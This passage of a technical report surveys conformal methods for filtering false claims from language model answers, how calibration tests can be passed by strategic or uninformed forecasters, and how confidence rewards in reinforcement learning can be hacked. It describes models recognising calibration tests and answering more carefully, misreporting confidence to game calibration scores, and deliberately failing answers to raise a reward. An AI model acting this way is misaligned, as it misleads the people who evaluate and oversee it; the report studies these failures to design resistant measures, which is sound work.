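A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so withholding all of it because of one doubtful sentence also discards true claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses conformal prediction to delete individual claims instead. GPT-4 splits an answer into separate claims, and the scoring layer scores each one. The most useful score in the paper comes from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain the claim, with GPT-4's stated confidence used to break ties.

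Suppose a calibration answer about a violinist contains four claims.

| Claim | Other answers that contain it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She plays the violin | 5 | yes |
| She studied in Vienna | 4 | yes |
| She won a prize in 1998 | 2 | no |
| She has recorded Bach | 1 | yes |

A threshold of 3 is the lowest whole number that removes the false claim, but it also removes the true claim about Bach. If a false claim has the highest score in an answer, only a threshold that deletes every claim is safe. With 200 marked answers, the layer finds the safe threshold for each, sorts them and takes the 181st smallest. If a new answer's own safe threshold is no higher than that, all the claims left in it are true. By the same ranking argument, this happens at least 90% of the time.

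Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They marked the answers by hand because they had found many errors in crowd workers' marks. Before filtering, about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% by deleting around half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. Deleting about a tenth had a similar effect on mathematics problems. When they repeatedly fitted the threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the results matched the target on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 points across splits.

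Deleting individual claims suits biographies better than reasoning, because a filtered proof may lose the step that defines a variable and keep the steps that use it. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o graph which steps depend on which. Their layer keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step depends on. An answer counts as correct only if each remaining step follows from the problem, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. On competition mathematics, about 90% of filtered answers met this standard, and the layer kept close to 80% of the claims.

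Coherent filtering also gave the model a better starting point for completing a solution. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The model's original error rate was 28%. With a 5% error target for the filter, it fell to 10% when the model completed coherently filtered solutions, but only to 26% when it completed solutions filtered claim by claim. Coherent filtering depends on the graph, and GPT-4o had trouble drawing one for long solutions with many steps.

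*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the answers intact and changes how often each one appears. In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 answers to each question. GPT-4o scored every claim, assuming the claims before it were right, and the layer multiplied the scores within each answer. Ten claims at 0.95 give a product of 0.60, so a long answer passes a strict threshold only if nearly every claim has a very high score. The layer then draws at random from the answers that pass and an explicit "I don't know", which has a fixed starting weight of 0.1. The 20 answers start with equal shares of the other 0.9.

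If 12 answers pass, their combined weight is 0.54, and the layer abstains with probability 0.1/0.64, or about 16%. If only one passes, the layer abstains 69% of the time. Calibration raises the threshold until the average probability of drawing a false answer, plus a small allowance for the new question, is within the error target.

The sampling method gives the same kind of average guarantee as deleting claims, but produces different answers. In mathematics, the claim filter left a very large share of proofs without a correct final answer once the target reached 60%. The sampling method degraded less, and the proofs it did return became more complete as the target rose. On biographies, a language model acting as judge rated the sampling method's answers higher when it gave one, but rated the method lower overall because it gave abstentions low ratings. Whether a user would prefer a heavily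 cut biography to "I don't know" probably depends on what the biography is for.

### Empty and trivial answers

All three methods count an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. A layer that deleted everything would therefore meet every target, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out. Even a layer that deletes less can meet its target this way. If it returns nothing for half of all questions, and 80% of its other answers are free of false claims, it meets a 90% target even though 20% of its non-empty answers contain false claims. The Clopper-Pearson certificate avoids this problem by counting only accepted answers.

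Emmenegger and colleagues found a mild case of this on biographies. Their method and the claim filter had the same target, but excluding abstentions, their method's answers were slightly less likely to be wholly true than the filter's. Their method had met part of the target by abstaining on people the model knew little about.

Trivial claims are harder to rule out than empty answers. Padding an answer with them doesn't help under Mohri and Hashimoto's main rule, because one false claim still makes the whole answer count as wrong. But they also describe a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims is true, and padding should raise that share. An answer with six true claims and four false ones is 60% true. Adding ten claims like "she was once a child" makes it 80% true without removing any of the errors. This is only arithmetic, and doesn't show whether models would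 learn to pad if developers selected them by such a score. Vaguer wording could raise the share in a similar way. The coherence rule would accept a series of logically sound remarks that have nothing to do with the question. Rubin-Toles and colleagues didn't add a relevance requirement because the models they studied always tried to answer.

One response is to measure what remains after filtering. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied models that receive a reference text along with the question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). They report how many filtered answers are non-empty and how many of those are free of errors. Among original answers that contained enough correct information to answer the question, they also report how many still do after filtering. Padding an answer with trivial claims can't raise this last measure,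 because those claims don't help answer the question. However, these are measurements on test sets, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover them.

By these measures, filters kept few of the true claims at high targets, whichever scoring method Chen and colleagues used. Using a larger model to score claims didn't reliably help, and in the Qwen3 family larger scorers did worse. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat the large ones with less than a hundredth of the computation.

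Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee and tell the user what it is. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) gives the example of a GPT-3.5 answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Guaranteeing a 90% chance that the filtered answer has no errors means deleting almost all of it, while a 63% guarantee keeps almost all of it. Their method gives up the fixed error rate and instead picks a level for each question so that about 70% of the claims should remain. It then reports that level to the user as the confidence that the whole filtered answer is correct. On medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured shares of error-free answers well.

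Better scores also allow more claims to be kept. At a fixed 90% level, a learned mixture of four scores kept 39% of the claims on average, while counting agreement among samples kept 24%. In both experiments, a language model marked the claims against reference answers, so the guarantee only covers agreement with those marks, which may be wrong.

### An average over cases

The 90% in these methods' guarantees is an average over all the questions the layer handles, so none of them establishes that a particular answer has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose that 80% of questions concern well-known people and the rest concern obscure people, and that 95% of the filtered answers about well-known people are free of errors, compared with 70% for obscure people. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the layer meets its target even though answers about obscure people are six times as likely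 to contain errors.

The conformal guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration set. With 200 calibration cases and no tied scores, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across sets, so an unlucky set may give 86% or 87%. The Clopper-Pearson certificate is stricter because its bound holds for at least 95% of the sets an engineer might draw.

No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual question without further assumptions. As with one-to-one recalibration maps, the marked answers can't be used to distinguish worlds that differ only on an unseen case. For example, a four-option question outside the calibration set could have a different right option in each of four worlds, and the method must treat it the same way in all four. To reach 90% coverage in each world, the method has to include each option with a probability of at least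 0.9. Its sets then contain at least 3.6 of the four options on average, which is no better than scoring the options at random. Cherian and colleagues cite general proofs that a method with exact individual coverage must return uninformative sets.

The argument does not apply to groups of questions, because a group can appear in the calibration set many times. If the groups don't overlap, a layer can run the procedure separately in each one. A 10% target needs at least nine marked cases per group and a 1% target needs at least 99, because with fewer the rank in step 3 is higher than the number of cases. At these minimums, the threshold is the highest score in the group, and the sets are likely to be large.

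For overlapping groups, Cherian and colleagues fit a threshold that depends on every group an answer belongs to. For a 10% error target, each calibration answer adds a penalty of 0.9 times the distance between its own safe threshold and the fitted one if its own is higher, and 0.1 times that distance if it is lower. Minimizing the total penalty balances these weights within every group, so about 10% of each group's answers have safe thresholds above the fitted one. The full method also includes the unseen case in the fit and adds some randomness, which makes the guarantee exact for every listed group.

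A test of this method used GPT-3.5's biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and allowed each answer up to three false claims. A stricter rule would have left little text, because the available scores didn't separate true claims from false ones well enough. With one threshold for everyone, the failure rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's page, but with group thresholds it was close to the target for both famous and obscure people. To do this, the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

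The guarantee is still an average within each group. Someone who asks about an obscure composer learns the error rate for obscure people, though the rate may be higher for obscure composers than for obscure footballers. Cherian and colleagues' method can also group answers by their reported level. Among answers in a given group with reported levels between 70% and 80%, the share that passes then equals the average reported level. This is close to the multicalibration described earlier, with a finite-sample guarantee for the listed groups and level ranges.

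### When use differs from calibration

The guarantees so far depend on exchangeability, which a change that looks harmless can break. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and the questions the same and changed only quantization, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how extreme the model's probabilities are. Operators change both for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model onto cheaper hardware.

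The experiments used eight models of up to about 7 billion parameters, four multiple-choice and classification benchmarks, three levels of quantization and four temperatures. The table shows coverage at 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5, where the target was 0.90.

| Benchmark | Same settings in calibration | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
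| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, a system with a target miss rate of 10% missed the right answer 36% of the time. On the fourth benchmark, the average miss rate stayed within a few percentage points of the target.

Temperature can do this because lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two options. Suppose a layer returns every option with a probability of at least 0.1. For the earlier question, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it returns three options at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, so it returns only two. If the third option is correct, the set now misses it, even though the model's ranking of the options hasn't changed.

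These averages don't isolate the effect of quantization, because nine of the eleven mismatched settings also had a different temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of the settings that predicts how bad a mismatch will be, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. On DBpedia-14, average coverage under mismatch ranged from 0.795 for one model to 0.946 for another. An engineer therefore can't assume that a change that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

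If the possible settings are known, the layer can calibrate a threshold for each one and always use the most lenient, which returns the largest sets. This guarantees the target coverage under every setting on the list. A second method uses the model's probabilities to estimate which settings are plausible for the current question, then applies the most lenient threshold among those. Part of its allowed error rate must be reserved for mistakes in that estimate, so its sets can be even larger than those of the first method. Both methods brought coverage back to the target in nearly all of the tests, but with larger sets. Neither guarantees coverage under a setting that isn't on the list.

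Claim filters have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-marked GPT-4 claims and applied them to answers by Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers sometimes fell below the target, mostly at high targets and most severely in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they kept few true claims and didn't meet it consistently with other models.

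They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. The test is harsh because they used only false claims that a language model accepted as something it might have written. But a filter that relies on a model's judgement will do worst on such claims.

Recalibrating on data that resemble the new conditions can restore the guarantee. When a quarter of the claims were planted errors in both the calibration answers and the test answers, the filter met its target again. When planted errors made up only 10% of the claims in the calibration answers, the filter still fell far short, so the engineer has to know roughly how common errors will be under the new conditions. Recalibration also made the threshold much stricter, because the scores didn't separate the planted errors from true claims, and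 the filter left far more answers empty.

Recalibration requires newly marked answers whenever the questions, the model or its settings change. A company that runs its own model can at least record those changes. But a customer using a commercial model over the internet may not learn that the provider has changed the quantization, and the first sign could be more errors in the answers that someone happens to check.

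A model's own behaviour might also cause a mismatch. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A related worry, that models recognise tests, suggests a problem for certificates. If a model can tell a calibration question from a real one and answers more carefully in calibration, the two kinds of case are no longer exchangeable. The layer would then set its threshold on the careful answers and let through too many of the less careful ones, and the calibration data alone would not reveal this.

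A partial defence is to calibrate on real use by marking a random sample of live answers. The sample is chosen after the model has answered, so the model can't answer those questions differently. This takes more work than using a public benchmark, because someone has to find the right answers to whatever users asked, and the certificate still applies only while users keep asking similar questions.

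## Can a forecaster pass a calibration test without being honest?

A model that recognises a test could mislead a scoring layer by answering more carefully than usual. It could also pass a calibration test by changing only its stated confidence.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Given its information, the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on 500 of them and a 0.1 chance on the other 500. It should get about 450 + 50 = 500 answers right. If it states a confidence of 0.5 every time, it is calibrated, although none of its 1,000 reports is honest. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, pointed out that the same is true of a weather forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain. This strategy is called base-rate reporting.

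The constant report has a worse Brier score (0.25) than the honest reports (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09). Foster and Hart (2023) give a simpler case. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% and one who always says 50% both have a calibration error of 0, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The difference comes from the hidden information discussed earlier, which a calibration test does not measure.

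The honest model can even get the worse calibration score. On the 1,000 questions, the expected ECE from chance alone is about 0.011 for the honest reports and about 0.008 for the constant report, because random deviations cancel better in one group of 1,000 than in two groups of 500. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that for the calibration measures in use before theirs, replacing every report with the average report never raises the error, whatever the outcomes.

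They also give a more extreme case, in which the chances of being right are scattered between 1/3 and 2/3, with no two the same, and the ECE is computed without bins. Each honest report then forms its own group and differs from the outcome (0 or 1) by at least 1/3, so honest reporting has an ECE of at least 1/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an ECE close to zero on a large sample. Even always reporting 0.51, which is miscalibrated, gives a lower ECE than honest reporting.

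### What an honest forecaster can expect

Dawid's main result concerns a forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and who draws every forecast from one probability distribution, updated on what has happened so far. The result applies to any rule for selecting days, provided each day is selected or skipped before its outcome is known. The rule might select days with a forecast near 30%, or days that follow rain. If it selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

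This suggests a stricter test than overall calibration. An honest forecaster expects to pass on every subset chosen in this way, but a forecaster who always says 0.5 fails when the tester selects the easy questions. The groups in multicalibration serve the same purpose and have the same limit, since someone has to think of a subset that reveals the misreporting.

Dawid found the theorem troubling because it means that a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. The problem would disappear if some distribution corrected its calibration on every possible sequence of outcomes, which Dawid thought doubtful but not impossible. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled this out by constructing weather that depends on the forecast. When the forecaster states a probability x of up to 0.5, it rains with probability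 x + 0.5. When x is higher, it rains with probability 1 − x. A forecast of 0.3 therefore means that it rains with probability 0.8, and every other forecast is wrong too.

### Calibration without knowledge

Oakes's construction works only if the forecast is predictable from the past. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can avoid it by randomizing, and can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about what produces them.

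In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) prove a slightly weaker version by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature.

1. Nature chooses the weather for t days. Each day the forecaster chooses one of the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The forecaster's loss is the calibration score, the average squared gap between forecast and frequency.
2. Suppose that Nature has to announce its plan first, including the odds of any lottery it uses. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest available forecast. These forecasts are correct apart from rounding, so the expected loss is at most 1/k if t is large enough.
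3. By the minimax theorem, when both players in such a game can randomize, the loss that the forecaster can guarantee doesn't depend on who announces a plan first.
4. The forecaster therefore has a random plan that keeps the expected loss at or below 1/k even when Nature chooses the weather with full knowledge of the plan.

In step 4, the forecaster no longer needs any information about the weather. Today's weather may depend on earlier forecasts, but it can't depend on the result of today's random draw.

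A forecaster can pass weaker tests without even randomizing. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a test that only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. To pass it, a forecaster starts with 0.5, then states 1 whenever the average forecast so far is too low and 0 whenever it is too high. This amounts to predicting with certainty that each day's weather will match the previous day's. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than 0.5, so after 1,000 days the average is off by at most 0.0005. This forecaster would fail a full calibration test, because it doesn't always rain on the day after rain.

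### Other tests have the same weakness

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that a very large class of tests can't stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. The result covers any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of outcomes and has a probability of at least 1 − ε of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. For every such test, some random strategy passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

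The proof replaces the calibration score in the game with the test's verdict. If Nature announces its plan first, the forecaster can state the true probabilities and will probably pass, because the test must be unlikely to reject an honest expert. The minimax theorem then implies that an ignorant forecaster can do as well, so the protection for honest experts also makes it possible to pass without knowing the true probabilities.

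Olszewski and Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as desired, even if the tester can collect outcomes forever and reject at any time. Their theorem requires that the test use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, and that the forecaster know the test. Choosing a test at random doesn't help if the forecaster knows the odds, but keeping the test secret does, because no single strategy passes all such tests. Shmaya similarly proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass practically any test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes.

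A tester can escape these theorems by requiring a complete theory in advance, including what the forecaster would say after events that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this kind that rarely rejects the truth and that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. A human expert can rarely supply such a theory, but an engineer can get a language model's forecasts for events that never happened by running it on invented histories. In practice, though, an ignorant forecaster may take an extremely long time to fail, as Foster and Vohra warn in their survey.

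### Comparison, restriction and computing cost

The most practical reply is to compare forecasters. A Brier score of 0.25 doesn't by itself show that a forecaster is hiding information, because the outcomes might have been as unpredictable as coin flips for everyone. Foster and Vohra make this point about the logarithmic score. The best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are, which the tester doesn't know. Proper scoring rules are therefore good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone.

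If the tester has a second set of reports on the same answers, they can calculate the probability each set gave to the outcomes. On the questions with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reports typically give ten outcomes a joint probability about 40 times as high as constant reports of 0.5 do. The survey describes a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that can identify the informed forecaster in a pair within a fixed time. But if neither forecaster is informed, both may pass a test meant to detect knowledge.

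The tester can also restrict the possible data. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) first shows why comparison with a fixed benchmark fails without such restrictions. Suppose a forecaster passes if they give the observed sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. For ten yes-or-no outcomes, there are 1,024 possible sequences. The forecaster picks one at random, gives it probability zero, and spreads the probability the benchmark gave it over the rest. Every other sequence then has a slightly higher probability than under the benchmark, so the forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

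If the tester knows that the outcomes are independent tosses of one coin, the forecaster can no longer use this trick, because he or she must name a single chance of heads. The tester can then compare that forecast with a benchmark that spreads its initial probability over all possible biases and is updated after each toss. A forecaster who named the wrong bias eventually predicts worse than the benchmark. Pomatto proves that this type of comparison works whenever a restriction makes testing possible, and that no other test is harder to manipulate for a given sample size and error rate.

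This requires the tester to know a lot already. Olszewski and Sandroni observe that someone who knew the outcomes were independent tosses could learn the bias from the data without an expert. Not every restriction helps, either. Their theorem still holds if the daily chance must lie between two limits, such as 0.2 and 0.8, but it doesn't cover a rule that keeps the chance away from 0.5. The minimax argument requires the forecaster to be able to state an average of Nature's options, and such a rule excludes 0.5, the average of 0.1 and 0.9. In the opening example, a tester who knew that every chance was 0.9 or 0.1 could immediately reject the constant forecast of 0.5.

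Cheating may also take too much computation. The minimax theorem shows that a strategy exists, but not that anyone can run it. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving computationally hard problems. Their working paper, Fortnow and Vohra (2006), gives an example based on factoring. The tester decodes the outcomes into a large number followed by other numbers. If the other numbers are the prime factors of the large one, the forecaster fails unless its forecasts gave those factors a probability of at least ε once the large number was known.

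A forecaster who states the true probabilities rarely fails, because factors with a true probability below ε rarely appear. But Nature may always produce the correct factors, so a forecaster who is sure of passing must be able to find them. No efficient method for doing so on ordinary computers is publicly known. This shows that some tests resist cheating, but ordinary calibration tests don't have this protection because they aren't built around a hard problem.

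### How a calibration measure can penalize honesty

The ignorant forecasters show that a good calibration score doesn't prove knowledge. A measure is called truthful if a forecaster who does know the probabilities gets the best score by stating them. A calibration measure should be complete, meaning that its error vanishes for calibrated forecasts on large samples, and sound, meaning that its error doesn't vanish for miscalibrated ones. The Brier score is truthful, but it isn't a calibration measure in the strict sense, because honest forecasts of fair coin flips score 0.25 however large the sample is.

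In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) use a sequence of three-step blocks to show how the usual measures fail. Each block starts with a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, followed by an outcome that is always 0 and then one that is always 1. The forecaster knows all this and sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

| Coin | Outcomes | Honest forecasts | Strategic forecasts |
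|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

Over 100 blocks, the honest forecaster states 0.5 for 100 coin flips. The number of 1s will typically differ from 50 by about four, which gives an ECE of about 0.013. The strategic forecaster also claims to be unsure about 100 certain outcomes, stating 0.5 for one that is the opposite of each flip. Exactly half of the outcomes with a forecast of 0.5 are then 1s, so the ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

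Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a similar gap exists outside contrived sequences, whenever outcomes are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. They use smooth calibration error, a version of calibration error that changes only slightly when the reports change slightly. The honest forecaster's total error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, while a strategic forecaster's grows far more slowly.

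Their remedy is to average smooth calibration error over all subsets of the steps, so that each step is included half of the time. A subset will often contain a coin flip without the outcome meant to balance it, so the trick loses most of its value. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, show that no complete and sound measure can entirely remove the incentive to lie when forecasts are made one after another. Suppose n fair coin flips are followed by n certain 1s, and every flip happens to come up 0. An honest forecaster now looks badly miscalibrated, having forecast 0.5 n times without a single 1. If the forecaster keeps stating 0.5 through the certain 1s, half of all the outcomes are 1s and the record looks perfectly calibrated.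 If the measure ignores order, lying therefore scores better than honesty on a long enough sequence. A longer proof extends the result to measures that depend on order.

This happens with a probability of only 1 in 2ⁿ, so the impossibility matters less than it sounds. Gokul and colleagues also build measures under which honesty is almost optimal. They subtract an allowance for sampling error from a calibration measure, then add a small multiple of the Brier score. The ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the sequence grows.

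### A truthful measure for a batch of answers

Exact truthfulness is possible when the forecaster makes all the reports without seeing any outcomes. Hartline and colleagues work in this setting, and assume that the outcomes are independent. Their measure, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), splits T answers at a random cut-off q between 0 and 1. It adds up the differences between report r and outcome y on each side, squares the two totals, and averages over all values of q:

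ATB = average over q of [ (Σ (r − y) where r < q)² + (Σ (r − y) where r ≥ q)² ] / T²

To see why honesty is optimal, take one side of the cut-off and let p be each answer's true chance of being right. Because the outcomes are independent, the expected squared total is

(Σ (r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p)

The first term is zero for honest reports. The second is noise, and its total across the two sides is the same wherever the cut-off falls, so the forecaster can't reduce it by moving answers from one side to the other.

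The squared version of ordinary binned ECE lacks this property because it also divides each squared total by the number of answers in the bin, so merging bins reduces the noise. In the example with 1,000 questions, the honest reports have an expected error of 0.00018 and a constant report of 0.5 has half that. Under ATB, both have 0.00009. Honesty is strictly better under ATB if the tester draws the questions at random from a large pool, because the share of easy ones then varies. The constant report's expected ATB rises to 0.00025, while the honest reports stay at 0.00009.

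The difference is far too small to expose base-rate reporting in one test. The constant report's ATB is the squared gap between the share of right answers and 0.5, and on about 45% of such tests it would be below 0.00009. Any complete measure has this limitation, because the constant report is calibrated. ATB removes the reward for hiding information, but the Brier score is still needed to detect missing information.

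### When people act on the forecasts

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, also require a measure to be decision-theoretic, meaning that a low error guarantees that people who act on the forecasts do almost as well as if they had repeated the best single action throughout. They prove that in sequential forecasting no decision-theoretic measure can be both truthful and complete. A measure is complete if the total error for honest forecasts of T coin flips grows no faster than √T. Under any decision-theoretic and complete measure, there is at least one sequence for which honest forecasts get an error proportional to T, while strategic forecasts keep it to about √T.

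The conflict comes from how people use thresholds. Someone who acts at 0.5 or above will act on a forecast of 0.501 but not on one of 0.499, although the two are nearly the same, and a forecaster can exploit this jump. U-calibration, an existing decision-theoretic measure, also rewards hedging, which means exaggerating one's uncertainty.

Qiao and Zhao's partial solution is a measure called step calibration error. It takes the answers from lowest to highest confidence, keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, and reports the largest absolute value the total reaches. In the table of ten answers near the start of this report, three of the five answers at 0.8 are right, but their confidences imply four, so the total is −1. Adding the answers at 0.9 brings it to −0.5, so the step calibration error is 1.

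As before, they average this error over random subsets of the steps. They also assume that a little random noise blurs each true probability, so that no one can place it exactly at a threshold. Then an honest forecaster's error is at most a modest factor times the lowest achievable error, plus a small added term. The factor grows as the noise shrinks. If the outcomes are independent, honesty comes within a constant factor of the lowest achievable error even without noise.

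### Marking a model on a random question set

In an ordinary benchmark, an evaluator draws questions from a pool and the model answers each one in a separate session, with no feedback. Base-rate reporting works here because it doesn't need feedback. On 1,000 questions with an accuracy near 50%, sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the reported confidence only needs to be within a point or two of the model's overall accuracy. A developer can estimate that accuracy from a marked sample, and the model may learn it in training.

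The incentive to hide information also carries over. If a perfectly calibrated model's honest confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the evaluator sorts them into ten bins, its expected ECE on 1,000 random questions is about 0.032. Stating 0.5 every time would lower that to about 0.013. ATB was designed for this setting, where the proof that exact truthfulness is impossible doesn't apply.

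Foster and Vohra's ignorant forecaster doesn't carry over to a model that sees no marks, because the strategy depends on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast. As in the earlier example of two worlds, the same reports can't be calibrated both when 90% of the answers are right and when 50% are. A forecaster with feedback would soon find out which is the case. Oakes's construction doesn't apply either, because an answer key written in advance doesn't change in response to the model's reports. The three-step blocks also don't apply, because working out what needs balancing requires marks.

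An honest model can still fail a benchmark's calibration test. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if it regards them as independent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with the same formula and, given its information, the formula has a 0.7 chance of being correct. The honest report is 0.7 each time, but the model will get either all 100 right or none.

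Such links also weaken ATB's guarantee. When two answers are either both right or both wrong, their errors add up if their confidences are on the same side of the cut-off. A forecaster can lower the expected error by giving them slightly different confidences, because the cut-off then sometimes falls between them.

The sequential results matter when a model gets feedback as it works. A coding agent, for example, may see whether each change passed its tests before it states its confidence in the next one. Suppose it stated 0.5 for a run of changes that all failed. If ECE is computed over the whole session, the agent could lower it by stating 0.5 for a few changes it was sure would pass. Drawing the tasks at random wouldn't prevent this, because Haghtalab and colleagues' gap exists even for independent outcomes. Scoring random subsets of the steps would make this strategy much less useful,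 and a Brier score would penalize the agent each time it stated 0.5 for a change it was sure would pass.

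## What happens when a model is trained on its confidence score?

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards an honest report assumes the answer is fixed. That assumption no longer holds when developers use the score as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each response a reward, and training makes responses like those with higher rewards more likely. Each response contains both an answer and a confidence, so training can also raise the reward by changing how often the model is right.

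### Failing on purpose

Suppose the reward is minus the Brier loss. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the best confidence to state is 0.7, which scores −0.21 on average. But the model could also write an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a blank, and state a confidence of 0. That confidence is accurate, so the score is 0. An honest attempt with probability p of being right scores at best −p(1 − p) on average, which is below zero unless the outcome is certain, so the reward nearly always favors a deliberately wrong answer.

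Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They count "Unknown" as a wrong answer, so a model can also hack the reward by declining to answer.

Adding 1 point for a right answer removes the incentive to fail deliberately. An honest attempt then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is 0.49 at p = 0.7, and a deliberate failure still earns 0. Since p² rises with p, answers that are more likely to be right earn more on average.

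But the bonus has to be large enough relative to the penalty. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty and leaves the bonus at 1, an honest attempt scores p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average. That is 0.28 at p = 0.7 but −0.12 at p = 0.3, so the model scores higher by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below one half. With four times the original penalty, that threshold rises to three quarters.

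### Rewards that can't be hacked this way

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward never favours dishonest confidence or deliberate failure if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence between 0 and 1. Call this common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
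3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The first two conditions concern the confidence. Stating c gives an expected reward of pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c), whose slope in c is (c − p)h(c). If h is negative, the expected reward rises until c = p and then falls, so the honest report gets the highest expected reward. If h is zero, the stated confidence doesn't affect the expected reward. This is true of the ordinary reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which meets all three conditions but doesn't reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately.

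The third condition is that, at a confidence of 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. A model that reports honestly then never lowers its expected reward by improving its answer. Its expected reward is pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), and the slope of this in p is f(p) − g(p). Because f never falls and g never rises, the slope is smallest at p = 0, where the condition keeps it from being negative.

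| Reward | Right answer at confidence 0 | Wrong answer at confidence 0 | Failing pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0 | 0 | never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | minus infinity | 0 | 0.648 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also proves that no fixed bonus can completely remove the logarithmic score's incentive to fail on purpose, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0. But a developer can shrink the penalty and set a lowest possible confidence. Tan and colleagues' models stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. With the logarithmic penalty divided by ln 202, a right answer at the lowest confidence scored 0 and a wrong one scored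 about −0.001, so failing on purpose no longer increased the reward.

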